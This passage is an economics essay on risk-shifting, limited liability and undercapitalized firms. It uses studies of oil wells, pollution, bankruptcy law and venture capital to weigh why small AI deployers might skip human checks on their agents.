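A firm that will probably fail anyway has a reason to gamble. Jensen and Meckling described this problem in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Economists now call it risk-shifting, because the owners shift risk onto the firm's lenders. Suppose a firm has $2 million in cash, owes a bank $3 million at the end of the year and can't raise more money. If it keeps the cash safe, the bank will take all of it. The owners could instead put the cash into a project that has a 10% chance of returning $10 million and otherwise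 returns nothing.

On average, the project loses half the money. But it raises the owners' expected payoff from nothing to $700,000, while reducing the bank's from $2 million to $300,000. If success would also keep the firm in business, the owners could gain future profits as well, so survival value gives them one more reason to take the gamble.

The same future profits can make one firm cautious and another reckless. In Gilpatric and Butler's model, a firm is worth *L + π + F(π)S*, where *L* is what its assets would fetch in a liquidation, *π* is this year's profit, *S* is its future profits, and *F(π)* is the share of those future profits it keeps. That share is close to zero after a disastrous year and close to one after a good year, and it rises fastest around the point where the firm defaults on its debts.

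A firm some way above the default point avoids risk, because a good year adds only that year's profit while a bad year also threatens its future. A firm below the default point has little future profit left to lose, so it has reason to gamble on a lucky year that might save it. Very healthy firms are close to neutral about risk, because no ordinary loss would put them in danger. Gilpatric and Butler suggest that economists who expect troubled firms to be timid and lawyers who expect them to gamble may both be right, but about firms at different distances from failure.

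They also find that managers who serve only the shareholders gamble more, because every outcome in which the firm goes under and the lenders go unpaid is equally bad for shareholders.

The evidence on whether firms do this is mixed. Companies that can wait usually put off investments when the future is very uncertain. Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, found that distressed firms instead invest more when volatility is higher, as they would if they were gambling.

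Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found instead that financially troubled companies took less risk, in a study of 184 American oil and gas companies. The industry is well suited to testing for gambling because companies report spending on exploratory wells, 26.4% of which failed, separately from spending on development wells in proven fields, 4.3% of which failed. A well takes a few months at most, so a lucky strike could save a struggling company in time. Yet companies in the most indebted quarter of the sample put a 21.6% smaller share of their investment into exploratory wells. Companies also cut back on risk in the years before they went bankrupt.

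Gilje used the energy price falls of 1998 and 2008 to rule out the possibility that companies already planning to take less risk had borrowed more. The falls hit some companies harder than others with similar debts because they owned different mixes of oil and gas. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% among the companies hit hardest, and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The companies in greater danger of default cut their risky drilling by more.

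The cuts were largest at companies that owed money to banks, had to repay it soon and had agreed to strict financial conditions. The banks had not forbidden exploration, but a company that broke its loan conditions would have had to deal with its bank. Jensen and Meckling themselves expected reputation to restrain owners who would need to raise money again.

In *When Do Firms Risk Shift?*, Denes (2017) studied venture capital funds that borrowed cheaply from the American government, under a programme that had few loan conditions and gave them little reason to worry about their reputation. Distressed funds took more risk by moving money into the riskier companies they already owned, and the lender's losses rose. This fits Gilje's finding fairly well, if most troubled firms avoid gambling because their lenders have power over them. The outsiders whom an AI agent might injure have no such power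 over the firm.

Gilje's result offers only limited reassurance about safety, because a firm trying to survive might save cash by cutting safety checks as well as exploration. Consistent with this, *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) finds more spills at firms whose cash flow has fallen.

Debt can also make firms hurry. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) found that heavily indebted oil and gas companies finished projects early, at the expense of long-run returns, especially when they were about to renegotiate their debts. The companies apparently wanted more collateral to show their lenders. An AI startup that needed something to show investors might likewise release an agent before fully testing it.

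### Founders and their investors

So far, the owners have cared only about average returns. However, a founder may have most of their wealth, their job and their reputation tied up in one company, and losing it would hurt them more than losing the money alone. If a founder minds losing the $2 million firm twice as much as its money value justifies, checks become worthwhile at a survival value of $8 million instead of $18 million. The same founder would also be more afraid of running out of cash, so this extra caution doesn't help if the checks themselves endanger the firm.

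Hired managers often depend heavily on one company too. In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) studied companies that faced new liability risks because researchers had identified carcinogens their workers were exposed to. These companies, especially the financially weak ones, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that generated a lot of cash. The purchases probably made the companies less likely to fail, though Gormley and Matsa suspect that managers were partly protecting themselves. Such an acquisition doesn't reduce the original hazard, but it gives the company more money to pay victims.

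A venture capital fund can tolerate more risk than a founder because it holds shares in many startups and makes most of its gains from a few of them. It loses its investment when a startup dies, but it can accept many such losses for a good enough chance of one enormous success. *Risk-Seeking Governance* argues that venture capitalists use their influence to persuade risk-averse founders to pursue riskier strategies. Venture capitalists have been giving founders more control and promising not to replace them with outside executives, while startups have defied regulators and run up billion-dollar losses. If the paper is right, job security may help persuade founders, since a founder who is sure of keeping the job has less to fear from a gamble that goes badly.

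In *Risky Business*, Norbäck, Persson and Tåg (2024) find that startups backed by venture capital prefer riskier strategies than independent ones, but only under certain conditions. These conditions depend on how venture funds pay their managers and on the funds owning startups only for a time.

Founders who are averse to risk can still underestimate it, and may then take less care than less averse founders who estimate it correctly. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. If the owners of the $2 million firm believe their agent is five times safer than it is, both with and without checks, they will think checks save only 0.3% of what they have at stake each year. They would then need to have $100 million at stake, instead of $20 million, before they bought checks.

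### Reputation and licences

Much of a firm's survival value is its reputation, which it can lose without going bankrupt. The $2 billion firm would survive a $50 million failure. But if the failure also cost it more than $30 million in lost business, its total loss would exceed $80 million, and the agent would no longer be worth deploying even with checks. So a rich, well-known firm might refuse an agent that it ought to deploy, while a small, unknown firm runs the same agent unchecked.

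How much business a firm loses when an accident damages its reputation depends on who its customers are and what they find out. Customers probably care more about harm to themselves than about harm to strangers. A firm that keeps an accident quiet may lose no business, so concern for its reputation also gives it a reason to hide accidents.

Firms in the same industry also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, and plant owners realized that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout quotes. If a careless AI deployer caused $100 million of reputational damage, spread equally across a hundred similar firms including itself, it would bear only $1 million of that damage. A shared reputation therefore gives firms a strong reason to police their competitors but little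 reason to be careful themselves.

The nuclear companies set up a body that inspects their plants, and it once passed damaging information about a plant owner to the federal regulator to get two of the owner's top executives fired. But the industry also protected its reputation by hiding information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer and embarrassing details began to come out, other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

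The regulator's power to take away a plant's licence backed up the industry's inspectors. A licence can be a useful stake because a firm with no money can still lose it, and because a regulator can take it away before an accident happens. Suppose the $2 million firm needed a licence to run its agent, and an inspector who found no human checks would close the firm down. If inspectors caught an unchecked agent in one year out of ten, the firm would have reason to pay for checks once its survival value exceeded about $2.4 million, instead of $18 million. A firm that expected to close soon anyway would still have little to lose from a shutdown.

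### Expected rescue

A government may protect owners from the losses that would otherwise make them careful. It is most likely to do this for firms that the rest of the economy depends on, which are often large and rich. Suppose owners with $22 million at stake come to believe there is a 10% chance that the government would pay for a disaster and leave them in charge. Their expected loss from a disaster falls to $19.8 million, and human checks are no longer worth the money. A firm of that size could hope for such a rescue only if a great many others relied on its software. A bank or an electricity company that deployed AI agents would have more reason to hope for one.

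A government rescue weakens the owners' incentives most if it pays the bill and lets them keep the firm. If the government compensates the victims but lets the firm fail, or saves the firm but wipes out the shareholders, the owners lose as much as they would have without a rescue, so their incentives aren't weakened. However, lenders who expect the government to repay them have less reason to charge more for risk or to monitor the firm, and Gilje's evidence suggests that monitoring by lenders is an important restraint.

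Charging firms in advance for this protection would restore some of their incentive to be careful, as an insurance premium does, but Trout finds that governments struggle to set the price. The American programmes that back up insurers against terrorism and nuclear operators against accidents have charged essentially flat rates, so firms saved little or nothing by being safer. The government phased out its promise to cover nuclear operators' liability because it worried that the promise weakened their incentive to be careful.

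Firms have reason to doubt a government that announces it will never rescue anyone, because once a disaster has happened, letting an essential industry collapse may cost more than saving it. Trout thinks advanced AI already meets one condition for an expected rescue, since experts can't rule out accidents large enough to force a government to act. The other condition is that the industry is too important to lose, which Trout considers increasingly likely. If so, AI companies may become less afraid of failure as more of the economy depends on them.

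## Evidence from oil, chemicals and other hazardous industries

Economists have tested both theories using decades of public records on the accidents and finances of oil producers, chemical plants and airlines. If firms are careless because they can't pay for the harm they cause, they should become safer when the law makes them or their owners liable for more of it. If they are careless because they are short of cash, they should become more dangerous as their money runs out, even if the law stays the same.

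The more convincing studies follow firms through a change in the law or a decline in their finances. Comparing small firms with large ones can't show whether the ability to survive failure affects risk-taking, since large firms may also be more skilled or experienced.

### Small firms and slow diseases

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that can take decades to cause illness, such as workplace carcinogens. A large company that expects such claims has a reason to hand the dangerous work to a small firm, which may have closed by the time the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins found that more small firms entered hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, as American courts were enforcing liability for these diseases more aggressively.

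The economist Judson Boomhower objects in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015) that this is a comparison across industries, so anything else that drew small firms into dangerous work in those years could look like an effect of liability.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compares American states, which introduced strict liability for pollution at different times. Strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe, though not among the smallest firms, as one would expect if those firms couldn't have paid anyway. Alberini and Austin suspect that small firms took on riskier processes, but found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. So the evidence that liability increases the number of small firms is fairly weak.

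### The Texas bonding rule

A change of law in Texas gives a much better test. Owners should plug oil and gas wells with cement when they finish using them, because an open well can leak into groundwater. Owners who go out of business before plugging their wells leave "orphan wells" for the state to plug. In 2001 and 2002, Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on companies for breaking oil and gas rules, usually because the company had closed and had no assets.

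In 2001 the legislature required every producer to post a bond, and *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) measured the effects. Nearly all the firms that posted bonds bought them from an insurer, which promised to pay the state, up to a limit, for pollution the firm left behind. Insurers charged risky firms more. Boomhower estimates that a safe operator with five wells might pay $330 a year and a risky one $2,475.

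The rule took effect in March 2002 and applied to each firm from its next annual licence renewal. The table shows the share of firms that left the industry in each year, counted from March to February. The figures come from the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

| Firms by output | 2001, before the rule | 2002, as the rule took effect | 2003, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
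| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Firms could not choose their renewal month. Exits jumped just as the rule began and fell back once every firm had renewed, so a general slump in the oil business is an unlikely explanation. Producers in neighbouring Louisiana, which had no new rule, did not exit in unusual numbers. The smallest 80% of Texas firms also cut their output by about 5%, while the largest 20% did not. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

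Departing firms abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. After adjusting for the number of sites each firm ran, orphan wells fell by 65% and violations of water-protection and well-plugging rules fell by 25%. Violations hardly changed among large producers, according to the American Economic Association's 2019 summary of the paper. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

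The evidence on blowouts and violations is weaker than the evidence on exits. Boomhower measures both changes from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before it took effect. Firms may have prepared early, but other causes are also possible. About half of the blowout records also lack a permit number, so Boomhower could not reliably test whether small firms accounted for the fall in blowouts.

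Lack of cash doesn't explain these results well. The rule added a cost for small firms, so any that were neglecting safety to save money should have neglected it more. But some of the improvement came from firms leaving, and those firms may have been short of cash as well as unable to pay for harm. The gains therefore came from both better care and less activity by the worst operators.

Rough figures for orphan wells suggest that small firms took too much risk, and not only more than large firms did. Boomhower estimates that each orphan well did about $111,000 of harm through contaminated groundwater and methane, in 2012 dollars, while plugging a well cost about $14,000. An owner who abandoned a well to save that money therefore did nearly eight dollars of harm for every dollar saved, and would have plugged the well if they had borne the whole loss.

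Almost all of the $111,000 is groundwater damage, and Boomhower warns that it rests on strong assumptions. The calculation uses just 24 confirmed cases of contamination and a survey of what people would pay to keep water wells clean. Still, abandoning the average oil or gas well would make sense only if the estimate were nearly eight times too high. But abandoning a well could make sense if it is unusually expensive to plug. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts typical American costs at $20,000 to $180,000, and the most expensive of these wells would cost more to plug than the harm Boomhower estimates.

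Boomhower is more cautious about the drop in production. Much of it was high-cost production whose harm to society may have exceeded its benefit.

Even with the rule, Texas regulators now report more than 10,000 orphan wells, according to Mother Jones (2025). One reason is that the bonds are small. A company with 100 wells has to post $250,000, or $2,500 a well, while a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000 to plug and clean up, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*.

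Owners can also sell a well before it becomes a burden. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells bringing in little revenue are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. If small firms bought old wells because they were better at running them, one might expect those wells to produce more oil than similar ones. The pattern looks more like the subsidiary in the running example, where the liability ends up with a firm that can't pay it. However, the sellers may have chosen to sell wells that they would have left unplugged themselves.

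### Protecting parent companies

In Texas, the law made firms liable for more of the harm they did, but the US Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* reduced the liability of some parent companies. Before the ruling, appeals courts in some parts of the country applied Superfund, the US law that makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites, to a parent company if it controlled the subsidiary that had polluted, or merely could have done so. The Supreme Court decided that a parent has to pay only if a court can pierce the corporate veil or if the parent ran the polluting plant itself.

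Courts elsewhere in the country already followed the narrower rule, so the ruling changed little there. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared subsidiaries' plants across the two areas before and after the ruling, including plants with the same parent in the same year.

Subsidiaries' toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5 to 9% where their parent companies gained protection. Their plants also became 12 to 25% less likely to change their production processes to cut pollution. Akey and Appel found no change in the plants' output, so the extra pollution seems to come from less care rather than more production. Pollution did not increase at plants without a parent company.

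This is probably the cleanest evidence that inability to pay matters in its own right. The ruling changed how much of a parent company's wealth a victim or regulator could reach. It took no cash from anyone, so a cash shortage can't explain the average rise in pollution.

A shortage of cash may still make the problem worse. Akey and Appel found the increase at plants with low Paydex scores, a credit score based on how promptly a business pays its bills. They treat a low score as a sign of insolvency (debts exceeding assets), but a plant may also pay late because it has run out of cash. The increase was also larger when the parent company was at high risk of failing.

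The study shows that risk increased, but not that it was excessive. Establishing that would require comparing the harm from the extra pollution with the money saved by spending less on cleaner processes, and Akey and Appel call the overall effect on welfare unclear.

### Firms running out of money

American plants that discharge waste into public waterways need a permit that limits each pollutant, and they must report what they release. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) used these reports to follow 351 companies that went bankrupt between 1992 and early 2020. Ohlrogge matched each of their 583 plants with five similar plants in the same industry whose owners didn't go bankrupt.

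The plants exceeded their discharge limits about 50% more often in the two years before bankruptcy than they had more than four years before it. Discharges of at least twice the permitted amount rose by roughly three-quarters. After the companies filed for bankruptcy, violations quickly fell back to their old level, and they stayed low at companies that reorganised and kept operating.

Bad management, which could cause both pollution and financial ruin, wouldn't explain why the same plants had been following a similar path to their matches several years earlier. The improvement after filing is harder to interpret, because 82% of the companies replaced their chief executive around that time. Ohlrogge thinks the companies got new managers mostly because their finances had improved.

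Plants could have lied in their reports, but that would probably make the effect look smaller than it is, because a company close to failure has more reason to conceal a violation than a healthy one does.

Ohlrogge also tried to find out whether these companies polluted because they couldn't pay for harm or because they were short of cash. Violations rose most at companies whose assets fell furthest short of their debts and at companies with the least cash. But many companies had both problems, and when Ohlrogge put both measures into one regression, neither had a statistically significant effect. The changes after filing slightly favour the cash explanation, because the companies with the least cash improved most, while the similar pattern for companies with the fewest assets was not statistically significant.

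Evidence from bankruptcies can't separate the two explanations either, because bankruptcy eases both problems. It stops creditors from collecting old debts and makes new loans easier to get, so the firm can afford to maintain its equipment. It also tends to make creditors the firm's new owners, and they have more to lose from a new liability than the old shareholders did.

Regulators base permit limits on what is technically and economically feasible, so pollution above a limit is not necessarily more than society would want. Ohlrogge's 50% is therefore evidence of more risk, but not necessarily of excessive risk. It fits Evans and Gilpatric's prediction that a firm that fears running out of cash will spend less on safety. It also fits Cohn and Deryugina's finding of oil spills after falls in cash flow.

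Research on profits and safety has given mixed results. Ohlrogge contrasts Rose (1990), who found that less profitable airlines were less safe, with Golbe (1986), who found no relationship. Low profits are a poor measure of either problem, since an airline can lose money for years while still holding plenty of cash and assets. Airlines also risk losing customers if they seem dangerous.

Nuclear power is an exception that may support the theory. Feinstein (1989) found no rise in safety violations at American nuclear plants as their credit ratings fell. Ohlrogge points out that these plants had to carry a great deal of insurance, at prices that reflected their risk. Carelessness could therefore cost even a financially weak owner money.

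### After the bill arrives

A firm that owes more than it can pay might gamble on a lucky recovery. *Thriving in the midst of financial distress* (Taillard, 2008) looked for this behavior among 270 companies facing asbestos claims, which surged after the Supreme Court overturned two large settlements in 1997 and 1999. People had usually inhaled the asbestos more than twenty years earlier, so the companies could no longer prevent the harm. The study therefore doesn't measure how much care companies take to prevent harm, but it does show what owners and managers do when an old liability suddenly threatens a healthy business.

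Most of the companies had enough insurance to avoid serious trouble, and the claims pushed only 15 into financial distress. Taillard found no sign that those 15 gambled. Nearly all of them sold sideline businesses or reorganised their operations, and their number of employees per dollar of sales fell by about 25%. Taillard suggests that banks were watching them closely, which agrees with Gilje's explanation for why indebted oil companies drilled fewer risky wells. But 15 companies is a very small sample, and all of them had profitable operations worth protecting.

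The outcome for owners complicates the theory of survival value. Share prices fell by about 70% when the trouble began. But 12 of the 15 companies put at least the part of the business with the asbestos claims through bankruptcy, where American law lets a company fund a trust for the victims and emerge free of further claims. Over the whole period of distress, shareholders did about as well on average as shareholders of other companies in the same industries, although some lost almost everything. If owners expect to keep a profitable firm after a ruinous liability, fear of losing its future profits will do less to make them careful.

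### From oil wells to AI agents

An orphan well stays in place, and Boomhower could match every one on the state's list to the company that had operated it. Harm done by an AI agent may be much harder to trace. Suppose victims of the agent in the running example could identify the deployer after only one failure in four. Under strict liability, the $2 billion firm would then expect to pay $250,000 a year in damages without human checks and $62,500 with them. The checks would reduce its expected damages by $187,500 but cost $300,000, so it would run the agent without them, as the $2 million firm does.

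Checks are worthwhile for the rich firm only if victims can trace more than 40% of failures. Below that, both firms would take too much risk. Researchers who compared small deployers with large ones would find no difference in care, and might wrongly conclude that inability to pay was harmless. Carcinogens are probably a closer parallel here than oil wells, because the harm they cause can take decades to discover.

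The results of the oil and chemical studies also depended on outsiders being able to see how careful a firm was. An inspector can check whether a well is plugged and whether a waste water sample exceeds the limit. Lenders can use such information too. In earlier work, Ohlrogge found that after an American court ruling gave environmental claims higher priority in bankruptcy, lenders monitored borrowers more strictly and borrowers adopted safer practices.

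Human checks on an AI agent are harder for outsiders to judge. If insurers can't tell real checks from token ones, a rule like the one in Texas might still drive the weakest deployers out of business, but those that remained would have little reason to take more care. But deployers can record every action an agent takes and how long a reviewer spent on it. In that respect, an agent may be easier to inspect than a steel casing far underground, provided the deployer keeps and shares the records.

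AI products also change much faster. A successful well can produce for twenty years or more, so an operator's record is a useful guide to its next year. A deployer might replace the model behind its agent twice in a year, and its record with the old model may be a poor guide to the new one. Precautions can also lapse faster. A chemical plant that stops maintaining its filters may take months to get worse, but a deployer that dismisses its reviewers loses their checks the same day. Ohlrogge measured a slow rise in violations before bankruptcy, and the rise could be much more sudden in a software company.

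Insurers in Texas could use a long record of accidents and violations to set their prices. Severe AI failures are too rare and too recent to provide such a record. In the running example, a group of 100 deployers would have a 13% chance of getting through a year without a severe failure if none of them used checks, and a 61% chance if all of them did. An insurer who saw no failures in a year would have little idea which kind of group it was insuring, and might charge careful and careless firms similar prices.

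Size may also be less of an advantage for AI deployers. Boomhower's model assumes that wells fail independently, so a firm with many wells is unlikely to have accidents at all of them together, and the wells that haven't failed help pay for those that have. A deployer that runs the same AI model in every part of its business could have the same failure everywhere at once. Such a firm may be judgment-proof even though it appears able to pay for any single failure.

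## When freedom to fail helps startups discover what works

The calculations so far have assumed that everyone knows the agent is worth $700,000 a year. A firm that tries something new seldom knows what it will be worth, and the best argument for letting weak firms take risks rests on this uncertainty. If nobody can tell in advance which uses of a technology will pay off, someone has to try them. Other firms learn from each trial, including the failures, without paying for it. Founders who had to bear the whole cost of failure would then try too few things, so the law should spare them some of it.

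Most of this argument holds up well, but the end is a problem because any loss that founders escape falls on someone else. That may be a bank that chose to lend or a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk.

### Finding out by trying

When Google was a startup in 1999, the search engine market was already crowded, and some venture capital firms weren't interested. Two others invested $12.5 million each, and by 2005 one of those stakes was worth 320 times as much. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) use cases like this in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* to argue that even experts cannot pick winners in advance.

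They also have data from one large and successful fund, which gave them the scores its partners had assigned to each startup when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The partners could barely tell which of the startups they backed would succeed. They may still have been good at rejecting hopeless ideas, because the scores cover only startups that the fund chose to back.

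Returns are also very uneven. Of the American startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and those startups produced about half of the total return.

A cheap test can make a project worth pursuing even if the project would otherwise lose money on average. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. It loses $10 on average, so nobody should fund it. But suppose a test comes out positive one time in ten, and a positive result raises the chance of success to 10%. After a positive result, the project is worth $890 on average, net of the $110 cost. Because this happens only one time in ten, the test is worth running if it costs less than $89.

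Venture capital funds invest in much the same way. According to *Risk-Seeking Governance*, a fund typically gives a startup enough money for 12 to 24 months and agrees on milestones with the founders. When the money runs low, the fund decides whether to invest again. Kerr and colleagues report that some of the best funds abandon more projects than almost anyone else. Large companies find it harder to abandon projects, partly because managers worry about their careers, and companies that can't stop a failing project tend to choose safer ones. Some of a rich deployer's caution may therefore come from how it is organized rather than from what it could lose.

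Staged funding can be bad for safety. A startup with a year's money left and a milestone to reach is like the firm Evans and Gilpatric describe that fears running out of cash, and it may neglect anything that doesn't help it reach the milestone.

Other firms can learn from a founder's failed trial without paying for it. A founder who discovers that customers don't want an AI bookkeeper saves the next one the expense of finding out. Kerr and colleagues cite research that found venture capital's benefits spread through whole industries and cities. They also followed new firms that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997. By 2007, 75% had closed, but the survivors employed more than three and a half times as many people as the entire group had at the start. Among similar firms without venture capital, 66% had closed, and the survivors employed two-thirds as many people as their group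 had at the start. Funds choose promising startups, so their money doesn't explain all of the difference.

Trials have also become much cheaper. Kerr and colleagues wrote in 2014 that an internet company that would have cost $5 million to set up a decade earlier might cost less than $50,000. AI has lowered the cost again. The startup investor Steve Blank writes in *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival* that founders can now build a first product in days, sometimes hours, and test several versions of a business at once. Cheaper trials weaken the case for protecting founders, since someone who risks $50,000 needs less protection than someone who risks $5 million, but they don't reduce the harm an accident would do.

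### Whether protection produces more trials

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) concludes that an employer who wants someone to explore should offer a contract that tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for long-term success. A manager paid for each month's results would have more reason to stick with what already worked.

Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory, where people had to find the best location for a simulated lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose contracts tolerated early failure ended up with the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid by performance throughout. Failure in the simulation didn't harm anyone else, so the experiment tests only whether tolerating failure encourages exploration.

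The law can also make failure easier to survive. Limited liability only partly protects the founders of small companies, because lenders often ask them to guarantee the company's loans personally. If the company can't repay them, the founder's losses depend on personal bankruptcy law.

In the United States, people who go bankrupt keep their future earnings and any assets below a limit that varies by state. The limit on home value, or home exemption, matters most. NBER's *Rules Change Entrepreneurial Activity* (2003) reports Fan and White's finding that homeowners were 35% more likely to own a business in states with high or unlimited home exemptions than in states with low ones. Homeowners were also 28% more likely to start a business where the exemption was unlimited. But renters, who have no home to protect, were 29% more likely to own a business in the high-exemption states, so some of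 the difference may come from other things about those states.

Armour and Cumming (2008), in *Bankruptcy Law and Entrepreneurship*, avoid this problem by comparing countries with themselves over time. They studied 15 countries in Europe and North America from 1990 to 2005 and measured how long bankrupt people had to wait before the law cancelled their remaining debts. Small business owners in the United States didn't have to wait. In Italy and Spain the law never cancelled the debts, which they counted as a wait lasting the rest of an average life. They estimate that shortening the wait by ten years raises self-employment by about 1%. Germany and the Netherlands first introduced release from debt in the late 1990s, and the estimate implies that these reforms raised self-employment by about 4.5% in Germany and 4.3% in the Netherlands.

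Those are modest effects, and self-employment is a poor measure of experiments, since it includes farmers and shopkeepers who do the same work as their parents. Armour and Cumming also found less self-employment where the law required new companies to have more capital. Lowering the requirement by €7,500, as France did in 2002, was associated with about 3% more self-employment.

Patents are a better measure of new ideas. In *Bankruptcy Codes and Innovation*, Acharya and Subramanian (2009) studied how the law treats companies that can't pay their debts. If creditors take control, they may close a company and sell its assets even though a new idea might still have succeeded, so a company with debts will avoid ideas that could fail. They compared industries that patent heavily with those that don't, both across countries and as countries changed their laws. Where creditors had weaker rights,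 the heavily patenting industries produced disproportionately more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more.

In *Personal Bankruptcy Law and Innovation around the World*, Cumming, Morck and colleagues (2024) similarly found that firms filed more patents after personal bankruptcy reforms that favored debtors. More firms also filed their first patent.

Cerqueiro and colleagues found the opposite in *Debtor Rights, Credit Supply, and Innovation*, which used changes in American states' bankruptcy laws. Stronger protection for debtors reduced the number of patents small firms produced, as well as the average quality of those patents and how much their quality varied. The fall in variation is especially hard to reconcile with the theory, because people who are free to fail should produce both more failures and more big successes.

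The likely reason is that lenders protect themselves. Berkowitz and White (2004), in *Bankruptcy and small firms' access to credit*, found that lenders in states with unlimited home exemptions refused small firms more often, lent them less and charged them more. *It's not (only) personal, it's business* examined 70 increases in the exemptions between 2006 and 2018 and also found that banks lent small businesses less. *Debtor protection and business dynamism* (2019) found more closures and job losses among young small firms, which took three years to appear. It attributes them partly to the lack of credit and partly to the earlier entry of weaker firms.

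Both sets of results could be right, because the reforms differed in size. A German founder who went from a lifetime of debt to a fresh start after seven years gained a great deal. American founders could already cancel their debts at once, and the states only let them keep more of their home's value. Armour and Cumming cite research on American states in which small increases in protection mainly reduced credit, while large ones mainly encouraged people to start businesses.

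In all these studies, much of the cost of failure falls on lenders, who can protect themselves in ways that accident victims can't. So the research gives some support for excusing founders from debts to banks, but hardly any for excusing them from debts to accident victims.

### When strangers pay for the trial

Suppose a trial of a new AI service has a 90% chance of losing $2 million and a 10% chance of gaining $30 million. On average it gains $1.2 million. It would probably ruin a founder who had to pay for it alone, but a fund that backed many such trials could expect to profit. If the trial couldn't hurt outsiders, society should want it to go ahead.

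If the trial also has a 2% chance of doing $100 million of harm to outsiders, whether or not the service sells, the expected harm is $2 million and society expects a net loss of $800,000. The investors still go ahead, because they have put $2 million into a company with a one in ten chance of being worth $32 million, or $3.2 million on average. Even if an accident always destroyed the company, the 2% risk would reduce their expected gain by only $64,000, to $1,136,000.

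A precaution that cost $100,000 and halved the chance of an accident would make the trial worth $100,000 to society. But it would save the investors only $32,000, so they would reject it, just as the $2 million firm rejects human checks.

If the lesson for other firms were worth more than $800,000, it could justify the trial even without the precaution. But other firms would usually learn nearly as much from a careful trial, so the lesson does little to justify skipping precautions, though it is a good reason to run more trials. In the running example, competitors could tell whether customers wanted the service about as well from an agent with human checks as from an unchecked one.

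A firm that can't afford the checks is a harder case, because the alternative to an unchecked trial may be no trial at all. Running the agent unchecked costs society $300,000 a year, so it is worthwhile only if what other firms learn from it is worth at least that much. They might well learn that much from the first firm to try a new kind of agent, but almost certainly not from the fiftieth to run the same one.

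Running the trial in stages can protect outsiders as well as investors. Suppose the company first spends $500,000 on a test with so few users that an accident would do only $5 million of harm. The chance of an accident is still 2%. Nine times out of ten, the company learns from the test that the service won't sell, and stops. One time in ten, it spends the other $1.5 million and gains $30 million overall, with a further 2% chance of doing $100 million of harm. Expected harm falls from $2 million to $300,000. Investors expect to gain $2.55 million before paying for any accident, so society's expected gain is $2.25 million, compared with an expected loss of $800,000 without stages.

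Investors would choose the staged trial even without the threat of liability, because it saves them money on the failures. But the trial protects outsiders only if the company stays small until it knows whether the service works.

### When suppliers withdraw

Liability can also stop trials that society should want. Vitek, an American company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants injured patients. Patients then sued DuPont, a wealthy company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. DuPont earned very little from implants. It and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

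In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after liability risk rose for polymer suppliers. Implant patenting fell sharply relative to patenting of other devices. The suppliers patented about as many polymers as before, so the damage to innovation appeared among their customers, the implant makers.

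Some of the implants that were never developed might have hurt people, as Vitek's did, so the fall in patents wasn't entirely a loss. But the suppliers withdrew from permanent implants in general, including kinds that had caused no trouble. A rich company that earns almost nothing from a product has little reason to find out which uses are safe.

Vitek's bankruptcy made DuPont the obvious company to sue. If courts treated AI developers the same way when a small deployer couldn't pay, a developer that earned a few thousand dollars a year from a medical startup might decide the startup wasn't worth the risk, and careful startups would then lose access along with careless ones.

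### Whether investors push startups too far

The law professor Matthew Wansley argues that venture capital leads startups to take excessive risks. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, he and Brian Broughman argue that funds get founders to gamble partly through the kind of shares the funds buy. A fund usually has the right to get its investment back before the founders receive anything. Suppose a fund invests $10 million for half of a company. If the company sells for $12 million, the fund takes $10 million and the founders get $2 million. If it sells for $100 million, the founders get $50 million. The founders gain so little from a modest success that they have little to lose by trying for a huge one.

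*Risk-Seeking Governance* describes startups that release unfinished products and neglect compliance to grow quickly, and others that sell an illegal product in the hope that its popularity will change the law. These strategies are the opposite of the staged trial, because they expose many people to a product before anyone knows how well it works.

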